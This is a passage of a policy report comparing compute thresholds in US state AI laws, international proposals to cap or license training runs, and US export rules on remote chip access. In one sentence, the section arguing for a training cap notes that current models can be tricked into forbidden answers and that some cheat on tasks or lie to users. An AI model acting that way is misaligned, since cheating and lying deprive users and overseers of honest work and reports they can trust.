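New York's law now closely follows California's. New York developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to PolicyRisk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

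Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit and framework requirements take effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese and an American company with the same revenue and model have the same duties, whereas under the export rules their nationality could decide whether they got the chips. Few developers are affected so far. The firm counts only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP, but it cites analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

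### Why the states added a revenue test

The $500 million revenue threshold is a test of the actor, though not of its nationality. California's legislature wrote in the statute that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute threshold alone serves that aim poorly, because a small company without a compliance department can rent enough chips to cross 10^26 FLOP. Revenue is also easier than FLOP for outsiders to check, at least for a listed company.

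Lobbying also influenced the revenue threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have been required from 2030. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it.

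New York originally identified large developers by their spending. Under the old test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a large developer was one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The state then replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, which the National Law Review links to Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiations.

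Replacing the spending test with a revenue test exempts laboratories that have billions of dollars from investors but no product and almost no revenue, even though they can train models as large as anyone's. Such a laboratory is a large developer only if a company with enough revenue controls it. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count if the investor lacks control, however much it has invested. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 doesn't become a large developer until 2027.

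California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in the same statute that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation might then be needed. Anthropic's proposed federal framework offers one remedy. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no customers while still exempting most start-ups.

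The EU threshold has no revenue test, and the fines can be proportionally heavier for small firms. A provider with a turnover of €5 billion faces a maximum fine of €150 million, or 3% of turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 million faces a maximum of €15 million, or 75%. The Commission must, however, keep fines proportionate. In California, a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold faces a maximum fine of 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation.

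### One model from a small firm and a large one

Suppose two companies each train a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about three months at 40% of peak throughput. One company has $20 million in annual revenue and the other $5 billion. Both offer their models in the EU and in all three states.

EU law presumes that both models pose systemic risk, so both companies have the same duties unless they successfully contest the presumption. Neither model is a frontier model under California, New York or Illinois law, regardless of the companies' revenue, because 3 × 10^25 is less than a third of the state threshold. Executive Order 14110 would not have required a report on either run.

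The large company may already be a frontier developer because of another, bigger model. California would still not require a transparency report for its 3 × 10^25 FLOP model. But the state's whistleblower protections cover foundation models generally, so they would protect the company's safety staff if they reported a catastrophic danger from the smaller model. The small company's staff would have no such protection under SB 53, because their employer isn't a frontier developer.

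If both companies later use another 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, each model's total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, above the state threshold. In California, the large company must then publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The small company must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the updated model, but SB 53 provides no civil penalty if it fails to.

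## The case for capping or licensing training runs by anyone

Some researchers think the present laws are far too permissive, because developers may legally exceed any compute threshold in them. In their view, a sufficiently capable AI model would endanger everyone, whoever built it, so governments should set a ceiling on training compute that no developer in any country may exceed. Most of them would also require a licence for runs somewhat below the ceiling. The ceilings in the four main proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

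### Why the rule would bind the states that write it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for limiting training runs by anyone. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply that definition before the model existed, so the treaty treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

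The argument for limiting everyone's training runs starts from how little developers understand their models. Engineers can't reliably predict from a model's hundreds of billions of numbers how it will act in a new situation. Developers also fail at easier problems, since users can trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite efforts to stop them. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, it matters little whether its builder is careful or reckless, or a democracy or a dictatorship. Many supporters of chip controls would dispute that last step.

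Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use compute as a proxy and set the limit well below the level they think dangerous.

The rule has to cover every country because developers in any exempt country could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A rule that restrained only America's rivals would also fail, because American companies could still build the dangerous model themselves. The treaty would therefore bind the United States and China first, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. For anyone who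 shares Sullivan's view of that lead, that drawback is close to decisive. Scher and colleagues accept it because they think a race to superintelligence is riskier.

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. The researchers were estimating the odds of something that has never happened, and they may have no good way of knowing them. But governments already demand strict safeguards against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry, so the argument would still have force if the estimate were several times too high. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists, so people who don't fear a rogue superintelligence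 might support it too.

### The draft international agreement

The draft allows anyone to carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, with a few exceptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published six months later, repeats these limits.

The middle band works as a demanding licence. The developer must report the run in advance to the treaty's technical agency and submit all its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a language model with 10^23 FLOP would need both American and Chinese approval.

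A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many of them are public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop anyone from substantially improving them.

The main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is low by current standards. It is a hundredth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws and a tenth of the EU's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used three times as much. The proposal sets the limit low to leave a margin, because training methods keep improving. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about two years developers could do with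 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^25 today.

For the same reason, the draft restricts research that would make general models more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. It acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that governments would otherwise have to keep lowering the limits until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Part of the draft would therefore apply to researchers who never use a large cluster.

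It also requires states, within 120 days, to bring any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s is a tiny quantity by the standards of export control. Their aggregate TPP is about 253,000, and the US licence exception for small exports let a single recipient have more than a hundred times as much every year.

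The technical agency's Director-General can grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can veto these exceptions.

The Director-General can also change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless both members of the Council approve it. Scher and colleagues see this unanimity requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty, but it makes the limits just as hard to tighten. If training methods improve and one of the two governments vetoes a lower limit, the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP while the models it allows become more capable.

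Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty, although companies from those states could still rent monitored chips in member states. If any state appeared to be building a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project through cyber operations and, as a last resort, attack it militarily. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

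The rule on chip sales makes the treaty partly actor-based. However, an outsider can escape the rule by joining the treaty and accepting the same limits as other members, while a Chinese company has no similar way to escape the US headquarters test.

### Licences below a higher ceiling

Other proposals leave much more room for licensed training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute, and negotiations to set up an international agency to enforce it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), *A Narrow Path* (2025), a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, requires a licence for training from 10^25 FLOP and bans it above 10^27, and also requires a licence for processing speeds from 10^17 FLOP per second and bans speeds above 10^19. At 16-bit precision, those speeds correspond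 to roughly 100 and 10,000 H100s.

*A Narrow Path* would also require developers to get a licence before modifying an existing model in a way that increases its abilities, however little compute the modification takes. This would cover improvements that use too little compute to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. But someone would have to judge beforehand whether a modification will make the model more capable, and Scher and colleagues chose a compute limit because they think nobody can reliably predict this.

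Koopmanschap and Barten report that Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has the same two training thresholds but speed limits ten times as high. It would require a licence for running speeds of 10^18 FLOP per second or more and ban speeds above 10^20. A limit on running speed addresses a danger that a training cap misses, because the owner of a finished model can run it faster, or run more copies, without further training.

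These two plans would have allowed most of the recent progress in AI under licence. According to MIRI, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Either plan would have required a licence for all 30, but the ban would have started at ten times the threshold in the state laws, which only a handful of models have crossed.

Both plans require an authority to approve large runs before they start, and both include ways to shut chips down remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten list no export controls on AI chips in either plan. Without such controls, a state could stay outside the agreement and keep buying chips, unless members found another way to press it to join.

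### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into the chips themselves. Under one proposed mechanism, offline licensing, each chip can perform a set number of FLOP before it shuts down or slows severely, until an authority issues a new licence. The owner can load the licence from a physical device, so the system works even for chips with no internet connection. A national regulator or treaty body could halt large training runs by refusing renewals, which is why the paper calls the whole regime a "Compute Pause Button".

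A budget for each chip does not by itself cap the size of a training run. An H100 working efficiently at 8 bits would use up a budget of 10^20 FLOP in about 28 hours, but 100,000 of them, each with that budget, could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP before any of them needed a renewal. The paper acknowledges that developers could evade limits on individual chips by splitting a large run into small pieces. To prevent this, the authority would need to know which chips were working on the same model.

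The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the proposal's strict limit, and since Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, the figure is probably a fair indication of the intended limit.

They are more definite about how the figure should change. A panel of experts would revise it regularly, and regulators would have the power to act quickly, as the European Commission can with its own threshold. Broad tests of ability could guide the panel. If a new model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, for example, the panel would have reason to lower the ceiling. The authors don't think such tests can establish that a model is safe, because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of.

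Al Ramiah and colleagues would apply their ceiling on training to everyone, but access to chips would still depend partly on the actor. They would use export controls for outsiders and other untrusted buyers, with licences and quotas that vary by buyer. They would also limit how many advanced chips each country produces, a system they compare to OPEC's oil quotas.

The table summarises the four proposals. In all of them, the training limits apply to every developer in a participating state, whatever its nationality.

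| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring from | Limits on speed or cluster size | Who permits a run | Chip sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | American and Chinese inspectors | Presumption of denial |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and any modification that increases abilities | Licence from 10^17 FLOP per second; ban above 10^19 | Licensing authority | No export controls listed |
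| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP per second; ban above 10^20 | Licensing authority | No export controls listed |
| Pause button | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Chips need regular licence renewals | Limits on how many chips can work together | National regulator or treaty body | Licences and quotas for each buyer |

### How quickly a cluster would reach each limit

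To estimate training times, Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 8-bit precision and average half their peak speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. Each H100 then performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16, so 10^22 FLOP takes around 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The same calculation gives the other times in this table.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
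|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

At 16 bits and 40% of peak speed, each run would take two and a half times as long.

The first row shows why the draft agreement sets its threshold at 16 chips. The owner of an undeclared cluster just below that size could enter the monitored band within a week, but would need two years of continuous computing to reach the banned level. With 1,000 chips, reaching the banned level would take less than a fortnight, so a cluster of that size has to be somewhere inspectors can see it.

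A ban at 10^27 FLOP concerns far fewer sites, because even 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach it. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would usually matter before the training ban, since a cluster running nonstop at its limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would take more than three years to complete 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20, it would take just under four months, so the training ban would matter more.

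### Licence or prohibition

All four proposals allow some large runs with permission, but they differ in how large a run any authority should be able to approve. Licensing preserves more of the benefits of AI than a cap does, and it keeps the regulator informed. Scher and colleagues want a monitored band partly so that the technical agency can examine the models trained in it and learn how fast methods are improving.

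Licensing depends on the regulator's ability to judge whether a training run is safe. Under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan, the authority could approve a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think that regulators know no better than anyone else how to make an advanced model safe, so approval at that scale would be a guess with very high stakes. A supporter of licensing could reply that the authority should let runs grow in small steps and test the model after each one. This would work if dangerous abilities appeared gradually and the tests detected them in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet tell when dangerous abilities will appear, and Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about dangers that no one tests for. People who have more confidence in testing have good reason to prefer a high ceiling with licences below it.

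The prohibition in the draft agreement is meant to end eventually, though perhaps not for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI safety problems and agree on which methods work, provided there are also strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want governments to count on it being enough.

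### Objections

A low cap would sacrifice whatever larger general models might have achieved, and it would be costly for the companies and investors that have bet on them. Scher and colleagues accept both points, but reply that people could keep using today's models and developers could still build new ones for particular tasks such as drug discovery. This would protect AI's current uses better than its future ones. Whether a cap is worth these losses depends mostly on the risk of catastrophe. The case for a cap is strong if the risk is 10%, but a ban lasting decades would be very hard to defend if the risk is one in a million.

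Critics also worry about the power such a regime would give those who run it. Under the draft agreement, two governments could block any training run above 10^22 FLOP anywhere in the treaty area, and officials could interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. The proposal acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers and suggests multilateral oversight, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. It also argues that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have power that nobody could check.

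That reply depends on a few people being able to control a superintelligence, which is unlikely according to the rest of the argument. It is consistent to fear both outcomes, but the comparison will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others will compare the treaty with ordinary AI regulation, and by that standard it is extraordinarily intrusive. Offline licensing raises a similar concern, since an authority that can withhold renewals could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, so governments might plausibly bargain with this power too.

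The most serious practical difficulty is cheating. A cap makes secret training more rewarding, because a state that reached 10^26 FLOP while everyone else stopped at 10^24 would have used a hundred times as much compute as any compliant rival. Scher and colleagues rely on inspections, whistleblowers and the intelligence services of the United States and China to catch violators. They also argue that cheating is self-defeating, since a superintelligence would kill the cheaters along with everyone else. This argument should deter governments that believe it, and the draft relies on sanctions and force for the rest.

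A higher cap is harder to break with a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state concealed them. With 10,000 chips, a cheater could break a cap of 10^24 in little more than a day, but would need about three years to break a cap of 10^27. The lower cap offers more protection if fairly small models turn out to be dangerous, but it is much harder to enforce against a determined state. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, but they decided that the benefits of keeping the chips in use were too great to give up.

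No government currently supports anything like the draft agreement, as its authors admit. MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until they suddenly gain it, and that a crisis or a surge of public concern could change matters quickly. In the meantime, it suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. States have agreed before to limit weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues say that such treaties show only that similar rules are feasible, and that a cap on AI could still fail.

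Waiting also makes a cap less useful. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, limits on further training come too late, and governments would have to control how people run the model as well. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to be a major problem. If newer models are capable enough, their draft would need much closer monitoring of how people use AI, or something like Aguirre's limit on running speed.

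## Export rules that restrict an activity for some actors only

US export rules restrict certain activities, although no US law caps the size of a training run. An **end-use clause** requires a licence when an exporter knows that a buyer will use an item for a particular purpose, even if the item would not otherwise need a licence for the destination country. BIS has written such clauses for advanced computing since 2022, but each applies only when the activity takes place in certain countries or serves companies based there.

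### The supercomputer clause of October 2022

Section 744.23 of the EAR originally required a licence for many chips and computers, including fairly ordinary ones, if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. One petaflops is 10^15 FLOP per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is enough space for about 400 large server racks.

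An H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so roughly 1,500 of them would meet the definition. Scientific simulations, including those that weapons designers run, usually need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The definition therefore fits warhead simulation better than language model training, though a big AI cluster would also meet it.

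The volume limit distinguishes a single tightly connected machine from computers scattered across a city that total 100 petaflops. A builder could avoid meeting the definition by spreading the machine over a larger space, but the longer connections would probably slow it down.

The clause applied regardless of the supercomputer's purpose, so a Chinese weather service and a Chinese weapons laboratory needed the same licence. It also applied regardless of the owner's nationality, so it covered a German carmaker's supercomputer in Shanghai but not a Chinese company's supercomputer in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap a year later with a headquarters test for advanced chips, which its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates to 17 November 2023. The test, in paragraph (a)(3) of the same section, covers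 exports "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies and BIS now dispute what "for an entity" means.

All these clauses depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. An exporter who suspects that a customer is building a supercomputer therefore can't avoid liability by declining to ask. This standard works fairly well for supercomputers, because it's hard to mistake the purpose of an order for thousands of matching processors and the network to connect them.

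### The May 2025 statement on training

In May 2025 BIS warned in a policy statement that suppliers might need a licence to sell advanced chips to cloud providers in any country. The warning covered suppliers who knew that the provider would use the chips to train an AI model for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS gave similar warnings about chips that a provider already owned, and about Americans who helped with the training.

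The statement explained how existing controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses could apply to a data centre. It set no compute threshold, so training a small model for a missile programme could need a licence, while training a very large one for a Chinese online retailer might not.

A chip seller can rarely know whether a general-purpose model will be used for military purposes. For example, a company might train a model to answer customers' questions, and an army might adapt it months later. If nobody involved in the sale knew of the army's plan, the warning would not apply. Someone who accepts Sullivan's claim that Chinese civilian technology flows directly to the security services could treat every Chinese customer as a military one, but the military-intelligence test would then add nothing to a headquarters test.

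National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the result. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they seemed able to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Smugglers probably took some of them into China, but there was less reason to smuggle chips that Chinese companies could apparently use legally over a network.

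BIS restated the headquarters test in its guidance of 31 May 2026, but the guidance had little effect on the rental business. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using their chips until further notice.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

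The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The headquarters test determines which companies are covered. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

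BIS says that this much computing power could help a rival develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The rationale is therefore still military, but the supplier no longer needs to know of any military plan. The customer's headquarters and the amount of compute are enough. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. It covers today's AI systems, not just the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.)

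The new section does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia from an American cloud company without triggering it. The cloud company would need a licence to offer the same chips in Frankfurt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for foreign data centres that US companies run.

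WilmerHale reads the 12 million TPP threshold as covering the combined access that companies from Macau and D:5 countries receive at a data centre. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s from one operator, they would together exceed the threshold, even though none of them had enough chips to train a very large model quickly. A single Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators would have 14,000 chips and stay under the threshold at every operator.

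The rule limits that second arrangement by counting **linked data centres** together. These are sites that share resources and balance work as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. The 2022 clause instead defined a supercomputer by its physical bounds. Combining the twenty sites for one training run would probably make them linked. The company could still use each site separately for inference, small experiments or generating synthetic data.

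BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 headquarters test. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that an export is "for an entity" if a company from a D:5 country or Macau is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre's computing capacity, meaning that it uses more than 50%. The two tests cover different arrangements, as these examples of foreign data centres with one large Chinese tenant show.

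| H100s in the data centre | H100s the tenant rents | Tenant's share | Aggregate TPP rented | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.9 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 14 million | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 8 million | No | No |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 79 million | No | Yes |

A supplier who knows of any arrangement except the third would need a licence under at least one of the tests. The 50% test is badly suited to preventing large training runs because it covers 60 chips in a small building but not 5,000 in a large one. The TPP threshold covers the 5,000 chips, but the 60 chips are still covered by the 50% test.

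### Duties after the chips arrive

Earlier chip controls mostly applied at the point of sale, but the new rule continues to apply to the hardware afterwards. If an operator in Frankfurt bought 2,000 H100s for German customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, the operator would need a licence even though no chip had moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the licence requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

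A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one. It must also collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

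These checks extend beyond the company that signs the rental contract. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A French developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway, train a model and supply it to a bank in Beijing. The firm that sold the servers to the Norwegian data centre would need a licence if it knew of the plan, even if it had never dealt with the developer or the bank.

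The one exception based on use is for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content for an online shop or social network. No licence is needed, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content.

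This is the most activity-based part of the rule, because a Chinese social network could use 10,000 H100s to rank videos but not to train a chatbot. It is also easy to abuse, since the company could train a language model on the same chips at night. Katten adds that the rule's explanatory text is inconsistent, because one passage would give operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

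The same 90 days apply to other data centres that already served companies from Macau or D:5 countries above the threshold. To continue, they must obtain a licence by about 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The threat of losing future supplies may still be enough to make an operator comply if it wants Nvidia's next generation of chips.

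### What 12 million TPP can train

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of hardware for a frontier developer. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s cross the threshold. Five 72-chip racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system also cross it. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule let suppliers send a customer more than twice as much each year without a licence. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 7,000 H100s.

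To convert the threshold into FLOP, divide it by the bit length. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If the chips average 35% of that peak, they complete about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP each second. Over 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, the total is:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That total is a fifth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a fiftieth of the 10^26 in the American state laws. At 40% of peak it would be 2.3 × 10^24, so the result doesn't depend much on the assumed utilisation. Training at 8 bits would double the total. The next table shows how long a tenant with exactly 12 million TPP would need for various runs.

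| Training run | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 44 days | 22 days |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10^26 FLOP, the state-law threshold | 12 years | 6 years |

The threshold would therefore obstruct a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model on rented compute, but it would not stop one from training a capable model below the frontier. A company could also use the permitted chips for inference or to improve a model that somebody else trained, both of which need far less compute than training from scratch.

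The 12 million TPP threshold limits how much capacity some customers can rent without a licence, but it does not limit the size of anyone's training runs. A Chinese tenant can stay at the limit and complete a run of any size by training for years. It can also rent more with a licence, use Chinese chips or buy H200s under the January 2026 rule, which allowed some buyers 75,000 each, about a hundred times the rental threshold. Section 744.24 does not require a licence for an American or German tenant in the same building to rent 100,000 H100s and train with 10^27 FLOP, unless the work is for a company from Macau or a D:5 country.

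A threshold on access, like Aguirre's limit on running speed, also covers inference, which BIS wants to restrict along with training. A tenant that used 2,000 H100s only for inference would exceed the threshold.

### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS believes the risk that someone will divert the chips to forbidden users is higher than normal in these countries. When it reviews applications, it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with American enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

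Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive 10,000 H100s without this licence, but a Malaysian company can't. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, which requires the supplier to get a licence if it knows that either company will rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese firm.

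The monthly reports must list the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents. BIS will be able to total the computing power that American companies acquire in the five countries, but the reports won't show how many FLOP those companies use to train a model.

BIS can add more countries, and it has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and other measures. Holland & Knight also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's summary names only the five countries, and the 2023 rule already required licences for the Emirates.

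### Whether BIS can regulate a service

Export law traditionally concerns things that someone ships or transmits. When a Chinese company rents chips in Frankfurt, the chips stay in Germany and the customer receives only the results of its computing. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity was a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology.

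BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the existing one was sufficient.

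BIS's answer is to regulate the hardware by requiring the licence for supplying or transferring chips. It treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which the 2018 Act already covers. It describes the rule as a logical extension of the headquarters test. This argument is strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies. The supercomputer clause already required licences based on expected use, and few people would call a chip shipment a service.

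The argument is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and is only signing a new customer. If every such contract counts as a transfer of the chips, BIS has in effect gained power over a service it once said it could not regulate. The argument for the 90-day requirement is weaker still, because the requirement applies to operators who may have the same chips and customers as when the rule appeared.

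BIS also claims that its older clause always covered remote users with more than half of a data centre's capacity. It advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. These claims are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice on cloud services, and a company that relied on that advice would have a sympathetic case.

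The administration may have been divided over the rule. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. A direct court challenge would be difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions. A company facing a penalty could still argue that BIS had exceeded its authority. Congress could settle most of the question by passing the bill. Until then, the rule is a less secure basis for controlling rented chips than for sold ones.

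### What a supplier can know

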